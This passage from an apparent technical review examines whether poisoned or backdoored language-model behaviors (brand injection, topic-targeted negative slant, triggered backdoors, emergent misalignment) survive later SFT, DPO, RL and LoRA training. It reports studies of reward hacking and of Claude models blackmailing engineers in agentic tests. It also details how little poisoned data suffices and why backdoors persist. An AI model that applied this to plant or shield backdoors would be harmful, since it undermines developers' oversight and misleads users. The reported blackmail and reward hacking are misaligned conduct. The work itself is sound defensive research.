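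Tam had already found a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates tweets by Democratic and Republican members of Congress. Pushing the activity along that direction could make the model's text partisan again. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output. The experiment shows that the model can still produce partisan text, but it isn't strong evidence of a hidden slant. Any model that can tell the two parties apart probably represents the difference somewhere, and a user who types ordinary questions can't adjust the model's internal activity.

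Post-training may also correct only the form of a bias that the training data make obvious. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews studies in which further preference training reduced explicit social bias but not implicit bias. For example, models may show little prejudice when a prompt states someone's race but much more when a dialect suggests it. The same review notes that post-trained models often lean further left than pretrained ones, so post-training can also introduce a slant.

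Experiments that deliberately change the pretraining data have given mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining data and text about misaligned AI systems to another's. The models then went through the same post-training and were tested with a system prompt that told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with the good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model with no added text, so the benefit of the good examples had lasted. But the model with the bad examples was also less misaligned than the one with no added text, perhaps because seeing bad behavior early made it easier for post-training to target. Other ways of adding the bad examples did leave lasting misalignment.

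Behavior that survives SFT may change little afterward. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind researchers applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The two versions of each model performed very similarly on tests of alignment, safety and cheating on coding tasks. The researchers had expected later stages such as reinforcement learning to matter more, and they warn that the result may not hold for other models. They didn't test planted behaviors, but their result casts doubt on the idea that every training stage substantially corrects a model's behavior.

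### Adding opposition on purpose

An evaluator who notices that a model favors HP can add printer questions with balanced answers to those already in the training data. In the earlier example, 5,000 more would raise the total gradient from 24 to 624. A triggered backdoor is harder to counter this way, because the evaluator would have to discover the trigger before seeing the behavior and writing data against it.

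The training method also matters. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to reduce stereotyping, using a score where 50 meant no preference for or against stereotypes. With SFT on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples, the score rarely fell below 50. With DPO, it kept falling, and the bias would have reversed without careful control. The gradients predict this difference, because SFT's average gradient is zero when the model matches the data, while a DPO pair keeps pushing the model in the same direction after it reaches balance.

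Evaluators still have to know what to look for. If they compared ten brands in each of 1,000 product categories, they would have 45,000 pairs to check. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 2,250 pairs would look slanted by chance. Many others would show real preferences that nobody planted. An unpoisoned model would help identify the planted ones, but a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web data may not have one.

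Internal measurements might help detect some broad behaviors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature associated with misalignment became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before their tests showed any misaligned answers. But they found this feature by studying models they already knew were misbehaving, and a preference for one brand of printer might not have such a noticeable feature.

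Even a known trait can be hard to remove. When Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give more varied answers, deep preferences fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. They conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove, but deep preferences were also rarer after SFT, at 10.8% of categories compared with 25.0% for shallow ones. If both reductions are shares of all categories, the training removed about two-fifths of each kind.

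Developers could instead remove SFT examples that show the unwanted trait, but Google DeepMind researchers report that this often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they studied in Gemini included negative emotion and confusion about dates. Filtering can stop the data from reinforcing a trait, but it doesn't add examples that counter the trait. If a developer deletes every response that recommends HP and adds nothing about printers, the model may have even fewer chances to learn a balanced answer.

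## Sentiment steering and content injection under later alignment

Content injection makes a model include something the attacker chose, such as a brand name or a link, in its answers. Sentiment steering makes it speak well or badly of a chosen subject. The main experiments on these poisons measured the behavior right after the poisoned training stage, so they are better evidence of how strong the behavior is at first than of how long it lasts.

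### Brand mentions and refusals on any request

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an attack called AutoPoison. They took ordinary prompts from a set of 52,000 SFT examples and had another language model write answers that mentioned McDonald's. In a second version, the answers explained why the assistant couldn't help. The prompts stayed the same and contained no trigger, so both versions are broad poisons.

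The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples and trained three models from OPT, an early family of open models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They tested these on about 15,000 prompts written by people and compared them with models trained on the clean data. The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned examples rose. When asked to name Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first.

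Larger OPT models picked up the brand mentions more readily, but the middle-sized one learned to refuse fastest. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 resisted the brand mentions better than OPT or the first Llama when the poison made up no more than 5% of the data. In their survey of fine-tuning attacks, Li and colleagues likewise found that an attack's success depends heavily on the model and doesn't rise steadily with size.

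Inserting "at McDonald's" at random points in existing answers had less effect than having a model write new answers around the brand.

Shu and colleagues counted only refusals that gave a reason, a measure that can understate a poison's effect. When they poisoned the data with a fixed refusal that gave no specific reason, the count fell as they added more of it, because the models increasingly copied that refusal. A later training stage that merely shortened refusals could likewise seem to remove the behavior.

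### Slanted answers on one topic

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted opinions that appear only when a user brings up a certain topic. For example, they wrote prompts about Joe Biden and paired them with subtly negative answers. These pairs made up 1% of the 52,000 SFT examples used to turn a 7-billion-parameter Llama model into an assistant called Alpaca.

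For comparison, the researchers trained other models on AutoPoison-style data, made by applying the same instruction to be negative about the topic to random prompts. The table shows how often each model responded negatively to 200 test prompts about the topic. The last column shows the rate for the model that wrote the training answers when they told it directly to be negative.

| Topic | Clean model | Poison on topic prompts | Poison on random prompts | Direct instruction |
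| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 34.5% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |

The 44.5% rate is probably close to the maximum, even though some backdoors have an ASR near 100%. Some test prompts ask for plain facts, such as which president Biden served under, and leave little room for a negative answer. The model with direct instructions reached only 44.0%. Increasing the poison beyond 1% didn't make the answers about Biden more negative, but 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05%, were enough to raise the rate from 0% to 26%.

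Abortion was the hardest topic to steer. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because the pretraining data contained much more about abortion than about OpenAI. If they're right, a model's opinions on topics that are rare in its pretraining data are easier for an attacker to change, and might also be easier for a developer to change back.

Yan and colleagues call their attack a backdoor, but they acknowledge that it is, strictly speaking, a targeted poisoning attack, because the condition is part of what the user asks about. That makes it a topic-conditioned poison, since clean training data can include questions about Biden even if the developer doesn't know about the attack.

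The behavior was still almost as selective as a triggered backdoor. After the researchers poisoned the model against Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by 1.5 percentage points and those about Donald Trump by 0.5. The largest spread to any related topic was 5.3 points, from OpenAI to DeepMind.

Aligning a model before it is poisoned doesn't prevent the poison from working. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already aligned. The poisoned model answered 29% of the Biden prompts negatively, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. This result doesn't show whether later alignment training would remove the slant.

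### Why a narrow topic is easy to poison

SFT trains a model to imitate its data, so if 1% of answers mention McDonald's and nothing in the prompts sets those examples apart, the model should learn to mention McDonald's about 1% of the time. But the original Alpaca data had only seven prompts that mentioned Biden. Adding 520 poisoned ones makes about 99% of the Biden examples negative, even though the poisoned examples are only 1% of the whole dataset.

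We can check this explanation against one of Yan and colleagues' experiments. They kept the poison at 0.5% of the data, or about 260 examples, and mixed in different numbers of clean answers about Biden. If the model simply averages the poisoned and clean examples, the rate of negative answers should be 44.5% times the poisoned share of the added Biden examples.

| Clean Biden examples added | Poisoned share | Predicted negative answers | Actual negative answers |
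| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| About 130 | 67% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| About 260 | 50% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| About 390 | 40% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| About 520 | 33% | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The fit is surprisingly good for such a simple calculation, but it's worse for another payload, a harmless line of code that the model inserted into Python programs. With no clean Python examples, the line appeared in 29.3% of answers. With about 520 clean examples, the calculation predicts 9.8%, but the actual rate was 1.2%, so clean data reduced the insertions more than averaging would suggest.

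These tests trained the model on clean and poisoned examples in the same stage. A later stage without poison would pull the rate toward zero, but a clean dataset like Alpaca's might have only seven examples directly relevant to the slant against Biden. Having few clean examples makes a topic easy to poison and also limits how much later training can correct it.

Spillover might still reduce the slant, though Yan and colleagues' results give a weak reason to doubt that it would reduce it much. The inner product in the one-step formula is the same with the two gradients in either order, so if training on Biden hardly affects answers about Harris, training on Harris may hardly affect answers about Biden. But the poisoned stage also included thousands of normal examples, which could have kept the model's other opinions in place. And general SFT removed most of the planted brand preferences in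 Graf and colleagues' larger models.

### Negative answers about one person

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on newer models in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing whether defenders can find the triggers. The entity-steering attack makes the model speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The sentiment-steering attack makes the model's tone strongly negative on any subject when the prompt contains an inserted trigger.

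The table gives the highest success rate for each attack. Most ToxScreen models had 10% poison in their training data, far more than Yan and colleagues usually used.

| Model | Entity steering | Sentiment steering with an inserted trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95% | 83% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 85% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 92% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 8% |

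Entity steering worked in every model, but the triggered attack failed in two of them, so a trigger doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor even before clean training begins. However, Hughes and colleagues were able to plant a triggered sentiment backdoor in OLMo 3, one of the two models, with a different training method that kept the model close to its original behavior on clean inputs. This backdoor worked 67% of the time.

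On prompts that didn't mention Musk, the entity-steering rate was between 0% and 3%. This is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because the researchers counted only negativity toward Musk, and an answer that doesn't discuss him can't count as a success. A better test would check whether the model had become more negative about other people, as Yan and colleagues did. The main results also don't give the rate for unpoisoned models on the prompts about Musk. These models may sometimes criticize him, so the increase caused by the poison could be smaller than the table suggests.

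Hughes and colleagues tried pruning the steered models, which removes parts of a network, but didn't retrain them on clean data. Removing half of the model's attention heads or other processing layers cut the success rate of triggered sentiment steering from 46% to about 26%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%. After they removed 90%, the steering rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. They interpret this as evidence that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades. The judge model may instead have misclassified some of the damaged text as negative.

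### Clean training after a brand poison

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested later training more directly in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, a study of quantization, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision to save memory. They trained small models on the 5,200 McDonald's examples from Shu and colleagues, then on clean examples from the same source.

After the clean training, the full-precision versions of Phi-2 and Gemma 2B mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of their answers, or about two in 1,500. Versions given ordinary fine-tuning without poison did so in 0.07%. Phi-3 Mini, which had received safety training before the attack, mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its answers after clean training.

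The clean training also removed excessive refusals. Phi-2 refused 0.67% of harmless requests and Gemma 2B refused 0.73%, both lower than the rates for unpoisoned versions with ordinary fine-tuning. The clean training in this test used the same prompts as the poison, with the original answers in place of the refusals.

These results support the claim that later training corrects a broad poison when there is plenty of exposure and opposition. But few developers would happen to have clean data so closely matched to the poison. All of the later training was SFT, so the results aren't direct evidence about DPO or reinforcement learning.

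Egashira and colleagues don't report how often the full-precision models mentioned McDonald's before the clean training, but the quantized models provide a rough estimate. The researchers restricted the clean training so that each weight stayed within the range that rounds to the same low-precision value, which left the quantized models unchanged. These models mentioned McDonald's in 36% to 75% of their answers, depending on the model and the rounding method. The full-precision rate before clean training was probably similar, so the drop was likely very large.

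Because of the restriction, the behavior also came back when someone quantized the cleaned model. This doesn't show that the poison would stay dormant after ordinary clean training. In a related test with insecure code, removing the restriction eliminated the attack, because clean training could then change the quantized model too. Still, very small weight changes stopped the brand mentions, and similarly small changes brought them back.

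### How preference training might treat these poisons

Whether DPO or reinforcement learning would counteract these poisons depends on how the answers are judged, and many developers use a language model as the judge. Shu et al. and Yan et al. both had GPT-4 rate clean and poisoned answers, though for other purposes, and the scores suggest which payloads such a judge would discourage.

| Payload | Clean score | Poisoned score | Difference |
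| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals with a reason | 8.07 | 4.36 | 3.71 |
| Negative about OpenAI | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Negative about Biden | 7.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Negative about abortion | 7.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Positive about Biden | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 8.07 | 7.95 | 0.12 |

The scores in the refusal and McDonald's rows are for example answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. The scores in the other rows are for answers from the trained models, so only large differences between the two groups are meaningful.

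If reinforcement learning used GPT-4's score as the reward, it would penalize refusals about 31 times as strongly as equally common brand mentions. The 0.12 difference for brand mentions is so small compared with the variation between answers that it may be due to chance. Training on this score might therefore correct excessive refusals quickly but leave the advertising in place, even though every user could see it.

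Negative steering falls in between. The judge often gave slanted answers lower scores without being asked to look for bias, so preference training could correct them even if the developer didn't know about the attack. Flattering answers lost fewer points, which might make positive steering harder to remove. All of this depends on the training including the model's own answers on the topic, which DPO pairs like those for Olmo 3 would not include.

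An attacker who can tamper with the preference data could use this training to inject content. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, includes this kind of attack. Suppose that in a few DPO pairs the preferred answer mentions a brand and the rejected one doesn't. As with the printer preference, each of these pairs makes the mention more likely, and clean pairs in which neither answer mentions the brand don't directly oppose it.

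In SFT, by contrast, every clean answer that leaves out the brand makes the model less likely to mention it, so the same small share of poison could have a larger effect in DPO than in SFT. Less training on clean data would also follow, since DPO comes near the end of training. Spillover from clean pairs might still weaken the poison's effect.

### Separating weak planting from later removal

A low rate at the end of training can mean that clean training removed the behavior or that the poison never took hold. To tell the difference, researchers need the rate in a clean model (*r*₀), the rate right after poisoning (*r*₁) and the rate after later training (*r*₂). The share of the effect that survives is then

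(*r*₂ − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Ideally, the clean model has had the same later training.

Triggered sentiment steering worked only 5% of the time in ToxScreen's OLMo 3 model before clean SFT, so a rate of 4% afterward would not show that SFT had removed a backdoor. If the entity-steering rate in the same model fell from 92% to 4%, the drop would be due to the clean training.

The calculation also becomes unreliable when the original effect is small. When Yan and colleagues used LoRA to poison a 7-billion-parameter model against abortion, negative answers rose only from 12.5% to 16.0%. With 200 test prompts, that is seven more negative answers, about as many as chance could produce. Researchers couldn't tell from this test whether later training had halved such an effect or left it untouched. In a 65-billion-parameter model, the same attack raised the rate from 15.5% to 28.0%, so a change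 from later training would be easier to detect.

None of these steering experiments reports all three rates for a poison followed by DPO or reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues report *r*₀ and *r*₁ but not *r*₂. Egashira and colleagues report *r*₀ and *r*₂, so *r*₁ has to be estimated from the quantized model. Graf and colleagues' before-and-after comparison covers only SFT.

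## How partial correction makes a broad behavior conditional

Suppose a poisoned model favors HP both when users ask it for advice and when it orders office supplies as a shopping agent. The later clean data include balanced answers to questions about printers but no shopping tasks. Training on these data might correct the advice but leave the purchases slanted. The slant would then appear only when the model is shopping, so shopping would act as a trigger even though the attacker never chose one.

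### How the gap opens

A small change to the two-parameter example shows when this can happen. Let the log-odds of the payload be *b* in agent tasks and *b* + *k* · *u* in chat, where *k* measures how differently the model represents the two contexts. The broad poison starts with *b* = 5 and *u* = 0, so the payload appears 99.3% of the time in both contexts.

If the clean data contain only chat, the gradient on *u* is always *k* times the gradient on *b*. When *b* falls by 1, *u* falls by *k*, and the log-odds in chat fall by 1 + *k*². Agent tasks therefore get only 1 / (1 + *k*²) of the correction that chat gets. The table shows what remains once training has reduced the payload to 0.67% in chat.

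| *k* | Share of the correction that reaches agent tasks | Payload in chat | Payload in agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.67% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.67% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.67% | 95.3% |

More chat training does little to reduce the behavior that remains in agent tasks, because the error signal in chat has almost vanished. With *k* = 1, the correction in the table takes 79 units of time. Using chat data alone to reduce the payload to 0.67% in agent tasks as well would take another 1.6 million units. Adam would shorten that time considerably, but the behavior in agent tasks now has much the same protection as a triggered backdoor, at least until a developer adds clean agent tasks.

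### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

In this example, clean data weaken the payload everywhere, but unevenly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a poison that did almost nothing on its own produced a backdoor once they mixed it with clean data.

In the main safety experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, the poison consisted of examples of reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by gaming the way it is graded. Each example came with a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" during training in the hope that the model won't misbehave when the prompt is absent. *Homeopathic Learning* builds on a concern raised in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that models might learn to show the unwanted behavior only when a contextual trigger is present.

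The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples and then asked it unrelated questions. When all 970 were poisoned, it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% (about 194) were poisoned and the rest were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. Both runs used the same number of training steps. The researchers report each run at its highest rate under the inoculation prompt, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger.

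Three other experiments gave much bigger differences. In the first, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and the researchers trained a copy of the original model on those lists. In the second, they used outdated bird names, which can lead a model to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. In the third, they trained an image classifier on digits that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labeled 7.

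| Behavior | Poison alone, with trigger | Clean data added, with trigger | Clean data added, no trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century answers | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Other digits labeled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The extra training steps don't explain the German result. The model still never answered in German when the researchers trained it on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. Removing the names from all the examples also eliminated the effect.

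The clean data had to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced the normal answers in the reward-hacking experiment with general instructions from Alpaca, the misalignment rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. With math problems, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with Alpaca eliminated the German answers.

### Why contrast moves the behavior to the trigger

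Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poison, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the trait could go with either one. Training favors small changes to the model, and the task makes up much more of each example than the name does, so a small change tied to the task is enough to fit the data. As a result, the trait becomes tied to the task. The tests use ordinary chat questions, which don't contain that task, so the trait doesn't appear.

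Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so the task does not predict the trait. The only other difference between the clean examples and those with the trait is the name Michael, so training ties the trait to that name, and the trait appears in any chat that mentions it.

According to their formula, the share of the trait that appears on chat prompts with the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

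Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 closely matched clean examples, and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3%.

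The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so getting a result close to the actual 72% doesn't test the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a large enough poison can work by itself, as it did in another small model after about 50,000 poisoned examples.

These experiments mixed the clean and poisoned data in one training set, so they don't directly test a later clean stage. The regression account depends on having both kinds of data at once, with clean examples training the model not to show the trait on the task while poisoned examples keep training it to show the trait. A later clean stage would have no poisoned examples to strengthen the link to the trigger, so the account gives no reason to expect clean SFT to make an existing backdoor stronger. SFT could still leave a behavior in place on inputs the clean data don't cover.

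### Mixing compared with a later stage

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on ordinary chat. They also trained it on mixtures of the same kinds of data, which helps separate the two cases. The table compares GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the usual questions with its rate when the prompt resembles a coding task. The last column is the difference between the two rates in log-odds. Dubiński and colleagues quote the rates in the first row from the original work on emergent misalignment, which may have used somewhat different prompts.

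| Training | Usual questions | With a coding cue | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Over 4.4 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | 0.1% | 0.41% | 1.4 |

Mixing a little chat data into the insecure code hid the misalignment on the usual questions but left much of it in coding contexts, which more than doubled the gap between the two. When the chat data came after the insecure code, the gap was no wider than before. The later training seems to have weakened the behavior everywhere in a model that already behaved worse in coding contexts. The results probably differ because the insecure code in a mixture keeps reinforcing the behavior in those contexts throughout training.

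The 0.41% in the last row is only about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from three models), and most of them came from two of the questions. The researchers describe the rate with the coding cue as ten times the usual rate, which would put the usual rate near 0.04% and the gap at 2.3, still close to the original gap.

Dubiński and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 chat examples. They are right that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. But their GPT-4o results don't show that the later training made the misbehavior conditional.

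### Safety training that covers only chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, provides stronger evidence of a later stage making a behavior conditional. The researchers trained models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly, then gave them RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests. The agentic tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

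The example with *k* predicts this result when the model represents chat and agent tasks very differently. The 70% is the highest figure across the agentic tests, so the model may have improved more on the others. The misalignment came from reward hacking rather than an attacker's data, but the calculation doesn't depend on where the behavior came from.

An attempt to reproduce the first part of the study gives a reason to measure every context before safety training begins. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models that reliably learned to reward hack but became misaligned only on some tests. Their 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of one set of tests, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the original emergent misalignment work. It had received no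 later safety training, so such training can't have caused the gap.

Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude 4, a released family of models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why these models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed engineers. Almost all of the models' safety training was chat without tools. The researchers now think that this training covered agentic situations poorly, and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI systems.

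One remedy was to add tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat-based safety training while leaving the user requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for these requests, but the models misbehaved substantially less in agentic tests. The additions may have made the training contexts more like agent tasks, so that more of the correction carried over to those tasks.

Training on chat data can also improve behavior in agent tasks if the data teach the right thing. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. This reduced misbehavior in the agentic tests as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios closely resembling those tests did. When the researchers skipped the step of rewriting the advice to fit Anthropic's principles for Claude, the misalignment rate was 19%, about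 19 times the rate with that step. So bad behavior doesn't always persist in contexts missing from the clean data.

### Telling a conditional behavior from a weaker one

To show that clean training made a behavior conditional, we need its rates in both contexts before and after training, because a higher rate in one context afterward could reflect a gap that already existed. The behavior has become more conditional if the gap in log-odds grows, but if both rates fall and the gap stays the same, it has become weaker in both contexts. The gap grows from 0 to 5 in the example with *k* = 1 and changes little in the GPT-4o experiment.

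This comparison needs many samples. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%, and a log-odds gap can't be calculated from a rate of zero. The unpoisoned baseline also has to be tested with the cue, in case the cue itself makes answers worse.

The wording of a test can also make later training look more effective than it was. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a behavior conditional on a pattern if it is much stronger with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. In one experiment, they trained a model on insecure code using one standard system prompt and tested it with another. This change alone significantly reduced the misalignment they measured. A developer who saw such a drop after clean training might credit the training, when the cause was that the test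 used a different system prompt from the poisoned data.

In some of the paper's other experiments, training with a fixed but irrelevant prompt also suppressed a trait in tests without that prompt, though in one experiment it made the trait generalize better. Each condition had only one run, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The results are still a good reason to test irrelevant cues alongside the suspected one.

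The clearest comparisons change a single detail. Kutasov and colleagues ran the same agentic scenario with different names for the AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI wasn't called Claude. Some of the good behavior it learned in safety training apparently depended on the name.

A model that passes a retest in the context where it was corrected may still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios similar to their agentic tests, which reduced misalignment on those tests from 22% to about 3%, and then to about 1% with more data. But this didn't reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit that covered other situations. A developer who finds that a model misbehaves only while shopping therefore needs to train it on clean shopping tasks and then test it on other agent tasks, such as booking travel.

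## Whether low-rank and sparse updates leave backdoors intact

Developers often adapt a model by training a small number of added weights and leaving the rest alone. This can change the model's response to any input, including a triggered one, even though the weights that store the backdoor stay fixed, because the output depends on all the weights together.

### How LoRA changes a layer

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a standard method for this kind of training. A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a matrix, *W*₀. LoRA freezes *W*₀ and trains two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, so the output of the layer becomes

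*W*₀ · *x* + (α/*r*) · *B* · *A* · *x*

The rank, *r*, is the number of rows in *A* and columns in *B*, and α is a constant that controls the size of the added term. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072, or 0.78% as many. *B* usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

The added term stays active when the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger adds *t* to the layer's input, making the triggered input *x* + *t*. The adapter then contributes (α/*r*) · *B* · *A* · *x*, just as it would without the trigger, plus (α/*r*) · *B* · *A* · *t*. The first part applies what the adapter learned from clean data to the triggered input, much as a lower *b* did in the two-parameter example. If this part is large enough, it can outweigh the backdoor that *W*₀ still contains.

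Training the full matrix doesn't necessarily change what the trigger contributes, either. For a clean input *x*ᵢ, let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the matrix is then *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢᵀ, where ᵀ turns the column of numbers into a row. Plain gradient descent adds up these terms, so the total change in the matrix, Δ*W*, affects the trigger direction by

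Δ*W* · *t* = −η Σ *g*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *t*)

If every clean input is at right angles to *t*, this sum is exactly zero. The trigger's contribution then never changes during training, even though all 16.8 million numbers can change. The lack of overlap between *t* and the clean inputs therefore protects the trigger, even if the update isn't low-rank.

A low rank can even weaken this protection. While *B* is zero, the first plain gradient step changes only *B*. After a step on input *x*, the output for another input *x*′ changes by

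−η (α/*r*)² *g* (*A* · *x*) · (*A* · *x*′)

The matrix *A* starts out random and maps 4,096 numbers to 16, so two inputs at right angles usually don't stay that way. At rank 16, the first training step on one clean input typically changes the contribution of a *t* of the same length by about a quarter (1/√16) as much as it changes the output for the clean input. This change can strengthen or weaken the backdoor, and the changes from many inputs partly cancel.

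The exact zero for full training also depends on plain gradient descent. Suppose a clean input is (2, 1) and the trigger direction is (1, −2), at right angles to it. A plain step changes the weights in proportion to (2, 1), so it doesn't affect the trigger. Adam's first step changes them in proportion to (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −2) is −1, so the trigger's contribution changes. Adam still leaves a weight alone if its gradient is always exactly zero, as it was for *w* in the two-parameter example.

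In full fine-tuning, weight decay shrinks the whole weight matrix, including the part that responds to the trigger. In LoRA, *W*₀ is frozen, so weight decay shrinks only *A* and *B*, which pulls the model back toward its poisoned starting point. Both effects are tiny at ordinary settings.

This calculation covers a single layer. In the middle of a real network, a layer's input mixes information from the whole text, so clean and triggered inputs will rarely be at right angles. Experiments are needed to measure how much LoRA disturbs a backdoor in practice.

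### Clean LoRA training on a poisoned model

In text classifiers, backdoors survive clean LoRA training far more often than they survive clean training of all the weights. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and Llama by training all of their weights on poisoned text. They assumed that the attacker knew the classifier's task but not which clean dataset the developer would use. For example, they planted a backdoor using one set of film reviews, then trained the model on clean reviews from another.

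The table shows the ASR after clean training. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compiled these figures from Zhao and colleagues' results. One trigger was a rare string of letters, and the other was an ordinary sentence.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews, all weights | Film reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, all weights | Product reviews, LoRA | Grammar, all weights | Grammar, LoRA |
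| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, rare string | 77.6% | 99.7% | 43.2% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 27.7% | 84.2% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, rare string | 13.8% | 99.7% | 46.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama, rare string | 33.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

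In all 18 comparisons, LoRA left an ASR at least as high as full fine-tuning did, and often far higher. But full fine-tuning also left an ASR of at least 90% in eight of them. On the grammar task it barely weakened the backdoor in any model, so updating every weight doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will fade.

Methods that train even fewer parameters gave similar results. In prompt tuning, a developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors that go in front of each input. The BERT backdoor with the rare string still had an ASR of 98.8% after prompt tuning on film reviews. For RoBERTa, however, the average ASR was 90.4% after P-tuning v1 but 58.8% after P-tuning v2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the larger number of weights that P-tuning v2 trains.

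The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was smaller when the trigger was a grammatical structure. In BERT, the attack success rate on film reviews was 79.3% after LoRA and 67.9% after full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the clean data might have contained this structure. If so, later training included the trigger, and the clean examples could have corrected the backdoor directly.

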